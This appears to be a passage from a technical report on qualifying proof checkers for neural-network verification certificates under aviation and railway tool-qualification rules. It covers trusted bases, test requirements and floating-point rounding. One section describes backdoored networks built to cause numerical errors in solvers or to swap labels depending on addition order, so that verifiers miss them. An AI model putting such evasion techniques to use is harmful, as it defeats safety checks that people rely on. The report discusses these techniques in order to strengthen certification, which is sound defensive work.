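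A proof checker fits this wording well. A solver might wrongly report that a signalling system is safe, and a program that checks the solver's proof is a measure for handling that failure. Unlike an aviation applicant under section 12.2.1, the supplier would not need to argue that checking a proof counts as verifying the output. But the supplier would still have to justify the checker as a T2 tool, so the railway rules also require trust in the checker instead of the solver.

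A tool's history of use can also count. *On the Adoption of Model Checking in Safety-Related Software Industry* (2012) points to "proven in use" in EN 50128 as an alternative to qualification. It also reports no known case of a model checker being qualified under the older aviation rules. A new certificate checker has no history of use, so this route has the same drawback as MTU's demand for good user experience.

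Railway practice also makes it easier to reuse an assessment. *TESSY tool qualification*, a page from the vendor Hitex for customers of a software testing tool, advertises that the testing company TÜV SÜD has certified TESSY as meeting the requirements for T2 tools under EN 50128 and as suitable for work under several other safety standards. Customers must still use the tool within the certificate's conditions. But a proof checker's developer could seek a similar assessment once and offer it to every customer, whereas an aviation applicant earns credit for one project at a time.

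None of this shows that a railway authority has approved a signalling system because a small program checked a solver's proof. Mebsout and Tinelli mention Prover and Systerel only for their method of comparing translations, and they do not name a signalling system, its safety integrity level or the body that approved it. The integrity level matters because an aviation authority would give far more weight to a case at level 4, the most demanding, than to one at level 1, the least demanding.

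An applicant who wants to cite railway practice should therefore ask the two companies to identify an approved installation and provide the independent assessor's report on it. The report should show whether the assessor relied on the proof checker or also required evidence about the solver. It should also show what testing the supplier still carried out. If the signalling system went through its full test programme, it would support only the modest use of a network certificate.

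## What the checker itself must satisfy

Under both the railway rules and section 12.2.1, the checker must be trusted in place of the solver. Premise 3 of the proposal is that establishing this trust takes less work for the checker than for the solver. In *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, Komendantskaya (2025) says the approach depends on two conditions: the checker should be significantly simpler than the verifier, and there should be strong guarantees that its code is correct. She considers the first condition met for Marabou, because its certificates reduce checking to Farkas' lemma. Marabou's original checker did not meet the second condition.

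If the checker accepts a certificate for a network file, an input condition P and an output condition Q, then the function that the file describes, evaluated in exact arithmetic, must satisfy Q on every input that satisfies P. A rejection implies nothing about the network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) shows that even a formally verified certifier can issue false certificates if it assumes real arithmetic and the network runs in floating point. An applicant therefore needs separate evidence about rounding in the deployed network.

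### The trusted base

The table lists what must be correct for an acceptance to have this meaning. Its examples use the small network from the worked example, with x between −1 and 1, h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(x − 0.5) and y = h1 − h2. The output y never exceeds 0.5.

| Part of the trusted base | An error that could let a false verdict through |
|---|---|
| Reading the files | The checker reads the output weight of h2 as −1 when the file has −0.5 |
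| Proof rules | A rule declares h1 active if its output is at least 0, instead of greater than 0 |
| Arithmetic | Rounding turns a total of 0 into a tiny negative number |
| Compiler and runtime | The compiled checker skips a test that its source code contains |
| Hardware | A memory fault changes the result |
| The person who reads the result | An engineer files an acceptance that belongs to an earlier version of the network |

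Hardware is the easiest of these to deal with, because the applicant can run the checker again on another machine.

Cordeiro and colleagues point out that VNN-LIB, the standard language for properties, has no formal semantics and no formally defined syntax, so nobody can prove that a program that reads it is sound. For an image, a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

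A VNN-LIB query can also only test whether a solution exists, so the engineer has to negate the property by hand. If the engineer forgets, a "holds" verdict means the network breaks the property on every permitted input, and a sound checker will still accept the certificate. An applicant can reduce this risk by defining a small input format and having the checker print the property back in its original, positive form.

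### Marabou's own checker

The first checker for Marabou's certificates is part of Marabou. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, it is written in C++ and computes in floating point. They expect a checker to meet a higher standard of reliability than the verifier, ideally with a proof of soundness, which this one lacks.

The checker's position inside Marabou is at least as serious a problem for certification. Marabou reads the network and constructs the query, and the checker presumably starts from the same query, so an error at that stage would affect both. Under Pothon's rule against shared components, the checker would not count as a dissimilar tool. An applicant could still use it during development, since it is extremely fast.

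### The checker proved in Imandra

In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues replaced the existing checker with a separate program and proved it sound. Imandra is a commercial theorem prover that also runs programs written in a subset of OCaml, so their proof applies to the same code that they execute.

The central function is only 15 lines long. At a leaf, it tests the contradiction. At a branching point, it checks that the split is on a ReLU in the query, computes the new bounds for each phase, and calls itself on both subtrees. It can also handle a split on a single variable, with one subtree for values up to a constant and the other for values above it.

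The theorem is that if the function accepts a tree, no assignment of values satisfies the query's equations, bounds and ReLU constraints. Its proof is a machine-checked form of the earlier argument that any counterexample would have to satisfy all the constraints at some leaf. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version that covered the use of Farkas' lemma and some properties of the tree but left certifying the whole program for later.

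The theorem assumes that the query is well formed, for example that its equations and bounds have matching dimensions. The proved program includes structural checks for this, and an applicant must make sure that the installed version runs them.

A reviewer should also read the theorem in the Imandra source. The paper's lemma on ReLU splits sets the upper bound of the ReLU's input to 0 in the active phase, which would exclude every positive input. This is presumably a misprint, since the code in the same paper correctly sets the lower bound to 0, but it shows that human readers can miss a wrong rule.

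Imandra calculates with real numbers of unlimited precision, which removes rounding from the checker. Other parts of the trusted base remain outside the proof.

- **The rules for ReLU lemmas.** Desmartin and colleagues implemented these rules but did not prove them sound. The theorem covers the certificate for y < 0.6 that splits on h1. It does not cover the shorter one that deduces from h1 ≥ 0.6 that h1 must be active.
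- **The step from network and property to query.** The checker takes the equations, bounds and ReLU constraints from the certificate that Marabou wrote. If Marabou misread the network file, the checker would accept a valid proof about a different network.
- **Imandra itself,** both as a prover and as the system that runs the program.

The lemma rules are probably the easiest gap to close, since each one follows from the shape of the ReLU. Until then, the applicant has to switch the lemmas off in Marabou, as the researchers did for their experiments. Isac and colleagues call that version of Marabou "highly unoptimized" and say the proved checker is limited to small networks because it doesn't support basic optimisations.

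The measured times also come from small networks. Each figure is an average per query.

| | Vehicle collision prediction (137 ReLUs) | Robot navigation (32 ReLUs) |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates checked | 276 | 180 |
| Marabou finds the proof | 5.40 seconds | 5.62 seconds |
| Marabou's own checker | 0.003 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 seconds | 26.72 seconds |

Desmartin and colleagues report a slowdown factor of 4.56 to 4.76 for the Imandra checker, measured against the time Marabou needed to find the proof. But the Imandra checker is about 8,000 times slower than Marabou's own checker on the first benchmark and 900 times slower on the second. The researchers attribute this difference mainly to exact arithmetic and to storing data in lists, which are better suited to proofs than to fast lookup.

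Twenty-five seconds is negligible for an applicant certifying one network. Certificate size is a greater concern, because the researchers left out the 50 certificates of 5 MB or more. An ACAS Xu certificate with hundreds of thousands of vectors would probably be far larger than 5 MB.

Both checkers accepted all 456 certificates, which is mildly reassuring about the C++ checker. But if every certificate was valid, the comparison did not test how either checker handles an invalid one.

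### Other proved code

Picid's Alethe proofs offer another route to a proved check. Carcara, which normally checks them, is a mature Rust program but has not been formally proved. Isac and colleagues note that existing software can translate Alethe proofs into proofs that Isabelle/HOL checks, and can translate a subset of the rules for Rocq. An applicant could use Carcara for everyday work and check the final network's proof in Isabelle. The equations at the root would still come from Marabou's unproved preprocessing.

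*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework in Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant. The framework includes a certificate format for the bound-propagation verifier α,β-CROWN. Each certificate lists the bounds on each neuron, the slopes of the linear inequalities, and any phases fixed by splits. The checker recomputes each step using a formal definition of the network and compares the results with the certificate. This is a step towards the bound-propagation certificates that Marabou's developers left to future work.

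Requiring a proved rule for average pooling would have ruled out the fault in auto_LiRPA, provided that the formal definition of pooling was right, because the library's bounds for overlapping windows were wrong and so could not have been proved. TorchLean's independence from α,β-CROWN is less clear, since Huan Zhang helped to develop both. An authority might ask who else had reviewed the formal definitions.

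On 30 queries about a handwritten-digit network, Lean confirmed only six properties, while an unproved α-CROWN program outside Lean reported 13 as verified. George and colleagues call the six "Lean-verified", but the program that replayed the bounds used ordinary floating-point numbers, which Lean's proof kernel cannot reason about. A Python script also converted the network and property files before Lean read them. An applicant would have to add both programs to the trusted base.

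TorchLean has an exact model of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, but it is slow. In an experiment on designing a neural controller, one stage took about 1,212 seconds with this model and 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes a certifier verified in Dafny, a language with a built-in program verifier. The certifier determines whether a classification is robust and does not check another tool's certificate, but like a proof checker, it is the last program to run before an engineer relies on the answer. It calculates with exact fractions.

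They also cite earlier experience that proving a program takes about ten times the effort of writing it. By that estimate, a proved checker of 1,000 lines would take as much effort as writing 10,000 lines of ordinary code, or about half of a 20,000-line verifier. The estimate is crude, but it supports premise 3. Proving the verifier itself would take as much effort as writing 200,000 lines, and the developers would have to repeat part of the work after every release.

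### Published faults in a certifier

Nobody appears to have reported a bug in a checker for neural network proofs, but few people have used one. In the nearest case, Tobler and colleagues found three faults in Leino and colleagues' robustness certifier, which had not been proved correct.

The certifier computes a limit L on how fast the difference between two of the network's output scores can change as the input changes. If an input moves by at most ε, the difference can change by at most ε × L. The certifier therefore certifies a classification as robust if the winning score exceeds every other score by more than ε × L.

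One bug made the certifier miscalculate L for networks with small weights. To expose it, Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of a digit classifier and doubled those in the next. This barely affects the true limits, but the certifier's values for L became far too small. It certified 98.42% of 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust at ε = 1.58. For 8,682 of those certified images, the researchers found an input within that distance that the classifier labelled differently.

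Another bug made the certifier accept any output whose scores were all equal. It should have rejected these ties because they have no winning margin. An attacker who knew the network's weights could search for inputs that produced a tie. In the remaining bug, floating-point rounding made L exactly zero for networks with extremely small weights.

These faults occurred in a program with a simple task, so a checker's small size alone is not enough reason to trust it. Ordinary test images probably would not have exposed them, because each fault needed unusual weights or an unusual output. Tests for a proof checker should therefore concentrate on ties, extreme numbers and deliberately damaged files.

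### Specimen requirements

At TQL-5, the applicant writes the Tool Operational Requirements and tests the installed checker against them. For Farkas certificates and ReLU networks, the requirements could be as short as this.

1. The checker shall construct all equations and bounds from the network file and the property file. It shall take none from the certificate.
2. It shall reject any layer type, field or number that its input format does not define.
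3. At each branching point, it shall check one subtree for each phase of a ReLU in the network, using the bounds for that phase.
4. At each leaf, it shall require a total below zero in which no inequality has a negative multiplier.
5. It shall accept a lemma only if a listed rule justifies it from bounds that the certificate has already established on the same branch.
6. It shall read numbers exactly and calculate with exact fractions.
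7. It shall report "accepted" only after every check has passed. The report shall state the property in positive form and give a cryptographic hash of each input file. A crash, timeout or unproven step shall never produce an acceptance or a successful exit code.
8. It shall accept every valid certificate in a reference set within stated limits on time and memory.

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file's contents that almost certainly changes if the file does. An auditor can use it to confirm which network the acceptance concerns. Requirement 5 prevents two lemmas from justifying each other and a bound that is true in one phase from affecting the other. Requirement 7 avoids the problem in Kind 2's chain, where a successful exit code could mean that the checker had received only one of the two proofs.

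### Tests with altered certificates

The certificate for y < 0.6 is small enough to check by hand, so it is a good basis for tests. An altered certificate may still be valid, so a tester cannot expect the checker to reject every one. The safest method is to attach each altered certificate to a false claim. A false claim has no valid certificate, so any acceptance means the checker is faulty.

**A missing branch.** Change the claim to y < 0.1, which is false, and delete the active branch. The remaining leaf gives

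(y − 0.1) + (h1 − h2 − y) + (−h1) + h2 = −0.1,

which is a genuine contradiction for the inactive phase. A checker that examined only the leaves present in the file would accept the claim. The Imandra checker's data type requires two subtrees at each branching point, so it cannot even represent this tree. For such a checker, the tester can put the inactive leaf's multipliers in both branches. This also catches a checker that sets h1 to zero for the inactive phase and forgets to restore its bounds before checking the active one.

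**A negative multiplier on an inequality.** The tester changes the claim to y < 0.4, which is also false. The active leaf's original multipliers now give 0.1 ≥ 0, which is true and therefore not a contradiction. If the tester changes all four multipliers from 1 to −1, the result is −0.1 ≥ 0, which looks like a contradiction. Negative multipliers are allowed on the two equations but not on the two inequalities, so a checker that did not test the signs would accept this invalid proof.

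Marabou's compact format lists multipliers only for equations, so a tester cannot write this error into the file. The checker could make the corresponding mistake when choosing between upper and lower bounds. A tester could check that choice by leaving the vector unchanged and claiming y < 0.4. The correct maximum is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, but a checker that mistakenly used y's upper bound of 1 would get −0.5 and accept the proof.

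One test of the checker is to change the output weight of h2 in the network file from −1 to −0.5 and leave the claim and certificate as they are. At x = 1 the output is now 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the claim y < 0.6 is false. If the checker takes its equations from the network file, the active leaf's total becomes −0.1 + 0.5 × h2. The h2 term no longer cancels and the total can reach 0.15, so the checker rejects the certificate. A checker that took its equations from the certificate would accept it. The Imandra checker would need an additional, trusted program to pass this test.

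If the tester changed the weight to −1.01 instead, the claim would remain true, and Marabou's original vector would still prove it, because the extra term, −0.01 × h2, can only lower the total. Accepting the proof would be correct, although the hash in the report would show that the file had changed.

The table adds tests for ties, rounding and lemmas.

| Altered input | Fault that would cause an acceptance | Requirement |
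|---|---|---|
| Claim y < 0.1, active branch missing | Checks only the leaves it finds | 3 |
| Claim y < 0.1, inactive leaf's multipliers in both branches | Carries bounds over from one phase to the other | 3 |
| Claim y < 0.4, negative multipliers in the active leaf | Ignores the signs of multipliers | 4 |
| Claim y < 0.5, original multipliers | Treats 0 ≥ 0 as a contradiction | 4 |
| Weight of h2 changed to −0.5 | Trusts equations in the certificate | 1 |
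| h2 = ReLU(x − 0.3), y = h1 − h2 − 0.1, claim y < 0.2 | Stores decimals as floating-point numbers | 6 |
| False claim that depends on two lemmas, each citing the other | Does not check the order of lemmas | 5 |

In the rounding test, the output reaches exactly 0.2 at x = 0.3, so the claim is false and the constants in the active leaf add up to 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0. Double-precision numbers cannot store these decimals exactly, so the computed total is about −2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷. A checker that accepted any negative total would then accept the false claim. Here the error arises when the program reads the numbers, so switching to exact arithmetic afterwards would not help.

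The applicant should repeat these tests at a realistic scale. SoundnessBench supplies claims with known counterexamples, and a deliberately broken verifier could write certificates for the claims about networks whose layers the checker supports. Even thousands of such tests cannot cover every false certificate, so a soundness theorem is still valuable. The tests also check the file reading and the final report, which the Imandra theorem does not cover.

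### Wrong rejections

A checker may also reject a valid certificate because of a bug, a size limit or an unsupported rule. The applicant then gets no certification credit for that proof and has to find another certificate or satisfy the objective by other means. A wrong rejection doesn't make the network less safe or create false confidence in it, so the applicant can design the checker to reject any certificate it cannot fully check.

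Requirement 8 is still necessary, because a checker that rejected everything would pass all the tests in the table. Frequent wrong rejections could also harm safety indirectly, because engineers near a deadline may be tempted to add a tolerance to the contradiction test or to allow unproven steps. The applicant should treat either change as a new version of the checker, with its own analysis and tests.

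### The tools behind a TQL-4 checker

If the applicant uses proofs to drop tests at software level A or B, the checker must be qualified to TQL-4, and the tools used to build and verify it must also be assessed. Section 4.4.e of DO-330, quoted in the Forum for Aeronautical Software's paper FTP1009, applies the test in section 12.2.1 to every tool in the checker's life cycle.

A tool that could introduce an error into the checker needs the same level as the checker, while one that could only fail to detect an error needs TQL-5. The table applies these rules to a proved checker.

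| Tool | Possible harm | Level if nobody verifies its output |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler, or a program that extracts code from a proof | Introduces an error into the checker | TQL-4 |
| Proof assistant | Accepts a false theorem about the checker | TQL-5 |
| Program that compares test results with expected ones | Misses a failed test | TQL-5 |

An applicant who qualifies a proof assistant does not also have to qualify the tools used to build and verify it. The Forum for Aeronautical Software explains that section 4.4.e applies only to tools at TQL-1 to TQL-4, and a proof assistant would be at TQL-5. The applicant would write operational requirements for the features of the proof assistant that the proof uses, then test those features. The tests should check that the proof assistant rejects false theorems.

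The applicant can also avoid qualifying the main proof assistant by verifying its output. If the proof assistant writes a complete proof, a small independent program can check that proof, and the applicant qualifies this program at TQL-5 instead. This applies the certificate proposal to the checker itself. Rocq already has coqchk for this purpose.

The compiler is harder to deal with because its qualification level does not fall. If its output is not verified, a compiler used to build a TQL-4 checker also needs TQL-4, and so does the compiler that built that compiler. The practical solution is to verify the output by testing the compiled checker thoroughly against its requirements. An applicant could also build the checker with two different compilers and compare the results on every certificate. Any difference would expose a fault, though in Pothon's view matching results alone would earn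 no credit.

Imandra both proves the theorem and runs the checker, so an applicant would have to assess these functions separately. Tests of the running checker could cover the execution, but the proving function would need qualification at TQL-5 if the applicant claimed credit for the theorem.

The simplest solution may be to claim no credit for the theorem and rely on ordinary reviews and tests, which is realistic when the checker's central function is 15 lines long. The proof assistant would then need no qualification, because it would not replace any required activity.

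FTP1009 is informational and does not bind an authority. But it quotes DO-330's requirement that the Tool Qualification Plan describe any qualification of other tools used to develop or verify the checker. An applicant can therefore put the chosen solution in that plan and get the authority's response before the proof work starts.

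## Whether the certificate concerns the deployed network

When a checker accepts a proof, the result applies only to a mathematical function on a stated set of inputs, however carefully the applicant built the checker. Premise 4 of the proposal is that the aircraft will compute this function and that the safety requirement doesn't depend on inputs outside this set. The checker can establish part of this premise if it reads the network file itself. The applicant needs separate arguments for rounding in the aircraft's computer and for the division of one requirement into many queries.

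### Constraints from the certificate

The Imandra checker of Desmartin and colleagues takes its query from Marabou instead of reading the network file. Besides the network's weights, the query contains a lower and an upper bound for every variable. The bounds on the network's inputs and outputs come from the property, but Marabou calculates the bounds on the hidden neurons by passing the input bounds forward through the layers.

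A wrong bound in the query is as harmful as a wrong weight. In the worked example, h1 can reach 1 and y can reach 0.5. Suppose a bug makes the verifier record 0.3 as the upper bound of h1. The verifier can then prove the false claim y < 0.4 without any split. If h1 is at most 0.3, h2 is at least 0 and y is at least 0.4, the left side of the output equation h1 − h2 − y = 0 is at most −0.1, so the equation cannot hold. The checker would accept this certificate because the constraints it received have no solution.

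### Deriving the constraints from the network file

The most direct remedy is for the checker to write the constraints itself. For a network of fully connected layers and ReLUs, this is a small job. The checker writes one equation for each neuron, using the weights and constant in the network file, and adds a ReLU constraint for each hidden neuron. It takes the input bounds and the negated output condition from the property file. It can compute starting bounds for the hidden neurons as exact fractions. In the example, x lies between −1 and 1, so x − 0.5 lies between −1.5 and 0.5, and h2 lies between 0 and 0.5.

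The certificate then supplies only splits, multipliers and lemmas. The checker does not have to rely on the verifier's numbering of the equations. If the two programs list the equations in different orders, the multipliers will be applied to the wrong equations and will probably fail to produce a contradiction. Any contradiction they did produce would still be genuine, because every equation in the combination describes the network. A mismatch can therefore cause the checker to reject a certificate, but not to accept a false verdict.

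Preprocessing is the main practical obstacle, because Marabou's multipliers may refer to simplified equations that the checker does not have. Some of these simplifications are easy to undo. In the worked example, the second and third equations, h2 − b2 − a2 = 0 and x − k − b2 = 0, both contain b2. A verifier might eliminate b2 by subtracting the third equation from the second, which leaves h2 − a2 − x + k = 0. A multiplier of 1 on this merged equation is the same as 1 on the second equation and −1 on the third, so the vector (−1, 1, 1) for the three remaining equations expands to (−1, 1, −1, 1), the original vector for the active leaf. A program could do this conversion for every leaf, and nobody would have to trust it, because the checker would reject a bad conversion. Simplifications that rely on the shape of a ReLU would need lemmas, like those in the search. Until somebody writes this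 program, an applicant could switch preprocessing off and accept a slower search.

The file formats partly support this remedy. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), which describes a new version of the property language, keeps the network out of the query so that tools can verify the deployed model file instead of a re-encoded copy. But the language still depends on ONNX, which has no formal semantics and continues to change. George and colleagues point out that an ONNX file's meaning depends on the operator-set versions it declares. They also warn that a certificate produced under the wrong padding convention (the rule for filling in the edges of an image) is still valid, but for a different computation. A checker should therefore reject any operator version that its own written definitions do not cover.

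### Two translators or a manual review

The second remedy is to compare two independent translations, as Kind 2 does with its own and JKind's. This is simpler for a ReLU network than for a control program, because both translations are lists of equations. A short program can compare them coefficient by coefficient and report every difference, whether or not it affects the property. But two translators may use the same ONNX library or follow the same vague documentation, and so make the same mistake. On Pothon's view, agreement between two unqualified translators would also earn no credit.

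Engineers could instead review the translation by hand. At five seconds per number, one engineer would need about 18 hours to compare the 13,000 parameters of an ACAS Xu network with the file, and about a century of working time for the 138 million parameters of the largest classifier in the 2026 competition. Spot checks would be faster but could easily miss a single wrong weight.

| Remedy | What it can miss | Work for the applicant |
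|---|---|---|
| The checker derives the constraints from the file | A wrong definition of a layer type in the checker | One file reader, qualified with the checker |
| A program compares two translations | An error that both translators make | Two translators, at least one of them qualified |
| Engineers review the translation | A single wrong number | Hours for a small network, impractical for a large one |

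The first remedy is the best choice for any network whose layers the checker can read. Manual review is still useful for layer definitions, because people can check a page of them better than thousands of weights. A second translator would be a good way to test the checker's file reader.

### Before and after the network file

Engineers usually train a network in one program and then convert it to ONNX. Cordeiro and colleagues describe this conversion as largely manual and unverified, and criticize most publications for assuming that a guarantee about the converted network extends to the original. An applicant can avoid this assumption by building the flight software from the converted file. A conversion error might then make the network less accurate, but the certificate would still apply to the deployed network. The applicant would also have to run the accuracy tests on the converted network.

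The step from the file to the aircraft is harder to avoid, and DO-333 requires evidence that it preserves the property. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the software running a network may, on its own, merge neighbouring layers, perform additions in parallel, or choose among different algorithms for a convolution. ONNX does not fix the order of the operations. With exact arithmetic, none of this would change the output.

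### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Computers usually run networks in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision, the most common format, keeps 24 binary digits. It can represent 16,777,216, which is 2^24, but not 16,777,217. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore leaves it unchanged, and subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Both the precision and the order of operations affect the answer.

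A Farkas certificate proves a property of the exact function, so the applicant needs to know how far the running code can stray from it. For a sum of n products, there is a standard bound, which *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* also uses:

error ≤ ((1 + u)^n − 1) × (sum of the absolute values of the terms)

Here u is the largest relative error of one rounding, which is 2^−24 (about 0.00000006) in single precision. Each term passes through at most n roundings, one for its multiplication and the rest for additions. The bound holds for any order of addition, provided no number is too large or too small for the format.

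Suppose an output neuron adds 1,000 terms whose absolute values total 10, and the property is that the output stays below zero. The first factor is about 0.00006, so the error can be as large as 0.0006. If the certificate proves that the exact output never exceeds −0.000001, the possible error is about 600 times the proved margin. The running code might therefore compute a positive number, so the proof alone does not show that the code satisfies the property.

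Real errors are usually well below this bound because many roundings cancel, but an applicant cannot rely on this cancellation with such a small margin. If the running total passes 4, a single rounding there can shift it by up to 0.00000024, and five shifts of that size in the same direction would use up the margin.

A complete verifier such as Marabou can prove any true property given enough time, even one that barely holds, so small margins are to be expected. The applicant can deal with this by using the verifier to prove a stronger property. If it proves that the output never exceeds −0.001, the margin is larger than the 0.0006 error bound, and neither the certificate format nor the checker has to change. If the stronger property is false, the applicant can retrain the network or run it in double precision, where the error bound is about 0.000000000001.

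A deeper network needs an error calculation for each layer, because later layers can magnify earlier errors. If every layer adds an error of 0.0006 and can double the error it receives, the total can reach 0.0006 after one layer, 0.0018 after two and 0.0042 after three. Someone must verify this calculation too, so it belongs in the qualified checker or in a separate analysis that engineers review. A generous margin also saves work later, because a certificate that proves a margin of 0.05 covers any processor and compiler whose total error stays below that figure.

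### Attacks that exploited rounding

Early attacks showed that such errors can be exploited in practice. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard searched for inputs that refuted a complete verifier's claims about a trained network. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results. According to *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022), their search worked on synthetic inputs and did not refute claims about the original test images.

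In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built a network with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on, and designed it to cause numerical errors in the optimisation solver that some verifiers use. A checker with exact arithmetic is a good defence against this attack, because the backdoor is present when the network is computed exactly, so no valid certificate can prove that it is absent.

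Exact arithmetic does not help against the attack in *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), because the attack exploits the arithmetic of the deployed network. It inserts a neuron into a handwritten-digit classifier to detect how the computer does addition. One version computes 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216, which is 0 in single precision and 1 in double. A result of 0 makes the network swap its labels, and accuracy falls from 98.11% to 0.11%.

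Three other versions detect the order of addition. The hardest to find adds 512 ones, then adds a huge number, then subtracts it. In that order the result is 512. If the computer starts with the huge number, each 1 disappears in rounding and the result is 0, which switches on the backdoor.

Szász and colleagues ran the order-detecting networks in eight environments, which differed in software library, processor type and the number of images the network received at once. They then gave all the networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations, with 100 test images each. The table shows the results, and its second column follows from the exact value of each sum.

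| Backdoored network | Behaviour in exact arithmetic | Environments in which the backdoor switched on | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Normal | Single precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | Labels swapped | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | Normal | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | Normal | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

One configuration already ran in single precision, so the researchers gave it a precision backdoor that switches on in double precision instead. Small changes were enough to trigger Order1. When the network ran in the PyTorch library on a graphics processor, its accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11% if it received one image at a time instead of ten.

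An exact checker would reject any certificate that hid the backdoor in Order1. For the other three rows, a verifier could produce a valid certificate, which the checker would correctly accept, even though the deployed network might swap its labels.

These networks are malicious, so they show what can happen, not what usually happens. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Toby Murray also tested ordinary networks, using the certifier that he, Tobler and Syeda had proved correct for exact arithmetic. He found false certificates for three image classifiers, but only when the limit on changes to the image was between 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual limits, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, his search refuted none of the test images' certificates.

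Murray then added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes nearly cancel, but the large numbers magnify the rounding errors about a millionfold. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of them, Murray found a permitted change to the image that altered its classification. Modifying two other classifiers in the same way produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

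### Proofs that allow for rounding

Murray's remedy, a version of the larger margin, is a new certifier that requires the winning score to lead by enough to cover the rounding errors at the original image and at any permitted variation of it. It rejected every false certificate he had found. On the ordinary digit classifier, the share of images certified fell only from 95.74% to 95.50%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, though comparing the network's results with a double-precision run raised it to 32.95%. In half precision, the new certifier certified no images.

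Murray's bound allows for every order of addition, which answers much of the problem Szász and colleagues raised. It assumes that each neuron computes an ordinary sum of products, so it would not automatically cover the faster convolution algorithms that Cordeiro and colleagues mention. It also requires activation functions that add no rounding error, so it covers ReLU but not tanh. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the certifier is a Python program that has not been proved correct.

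Szász and colleagues do not offer a verifier that is sound for deployed networks, and they expect that one would need strong assumptions about the environment. They do prove that simple interval bounds are reliable if the verifier uses exactly the same order of additions, precision and rounding as the deployed network. An aircraft maker is well placed to meet such assumptions because it can choose one processor and one compiler, fix the order of operations in the source code, and forbid the runtime choices that make a network on a graphics processor unpredictable.

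An applicant could also verify the finished code directly, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) studies general software verifiers on network code. Earlier work had suggested that these verifiers' support for floating point does not extend to networks. Cordeiro and colleagues report that existing tools struggle with the size of such code. Integer arithmetic avoids the dependence on the order of operations, but verifiers for integer networks use different mathematics from Marabou, so Farkas certificates would not work unchanged. For a small ReLU network, proving a margin seems to require the least work.

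### Covering the required region

A safety requirement may need many certificates, either because its region has an awkward shape or because one large query takes too long. Each certificate then covers a box (one interval for each input), and somebody has to show that the boxes cover the whole region.

Suppose a simplified collision-avoidance network has two inputs, the distance to an intruder and the intruder's bearing from the aircraft's nose. The network must never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is within 10 km and within 6 degrees of the nose. The engineers have four accepted certificates.

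| Box | Distance (km) | Bearing (degrees) | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 4 | −6 to 6 | 48 |
| B | 4 to 10 | −6 to 0 | 36 |
| C | 4 to 7 | 0 to 6 | 18 |
| D | 7 to 10 | 1 to 6 | 15 |

The region has an area of 120, but the boxes add up to 117. The missing part lies between 7 and 10 km and between 0 and 1 degree. An intruder 8 km away at half a degree, almost straight ahead, is in none of the boxes, although all four proofs are correct.

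Adding up the areas can miss a gap. If box A reached to 4.25 km, its area would be 51 and the total would be exactly 120, but the gap would remain because A would overlap B and C. A reliable test cuts the region along every edge of every box and checks that each resulting cell lies in at least one box. Here the cuts make nine cells, one of which lies outside every box. With five inputs and 100 boxes, there could be about 300 billion cells.

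A better method is to split the whole region, which leaves no gaps. The engineers would split it at 4 km, then the farther part at 0 degrees, and then the positive bearings at 7 km. The last piece runs from 0 to 6 degrees, so the certificate for box D does not fit it and the checker rejects the proof. The Imandra checker already accepts splits on a single variable, so it could check this tree of splits along with the certificates below it.

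Unit conversions can leave smaller gaps. Komendantskaya divides the proof about a system into three lemmas. The first is about the network's numerical inputs and outputs, the second adds the conversion between real measurements and those numbers, and the third is about the whole system. A certificate proves only the first. If the network receives the distance divided by 3, for example, the edge at 7 km becomes 2.333..., and an engineer who ends one box at 2.333 and starts the next at 2.334 leaves a 3-metre gap. Rounding outwards makes the boxes overlap, which is harmless.

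Curved regions cause a different difficulty. In Komendantskaya's example, a car follows another and must brake with at least a constant force whenever the distance exceeds v²/2B, where v is the closing speed and B the braking constant. With B at 5 m/s², the limit is 10 metres at 10 m/s and 40 metres at 20 m/s. A single box covering speeds from 10 to 20 m/s has to start at 10 metres, so it includes many states the requirement leaves out, and the verifier may find an irrelevant counterexample among them. Narrower boxes reduce the problem. For example, a box for speeds from 19 to 20 m/s can start at 36.1 metres.

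### Gaps that a qualified verifier would share

Most of these problems would remain if the applicant qualified the verifier and used no certificates.

| Possible mismatch | Qualified verifier | Qualified checker |
|---|---|---|
| The constraints differ from the network file | Qualification tests include the file reader | Open if the constraints come from the certificate, covered by qualification if the checker derives them |
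| The flight code differs from the network file | Open | Open |
| The flight code rounds its results | Open unless the proof allows for rounding | Open unless the proof allows for rounding |
| Separate boxes leave a gap | Open | Open unless one checked tree joins them |
| The intervals do not express the requirement | Open | Open |

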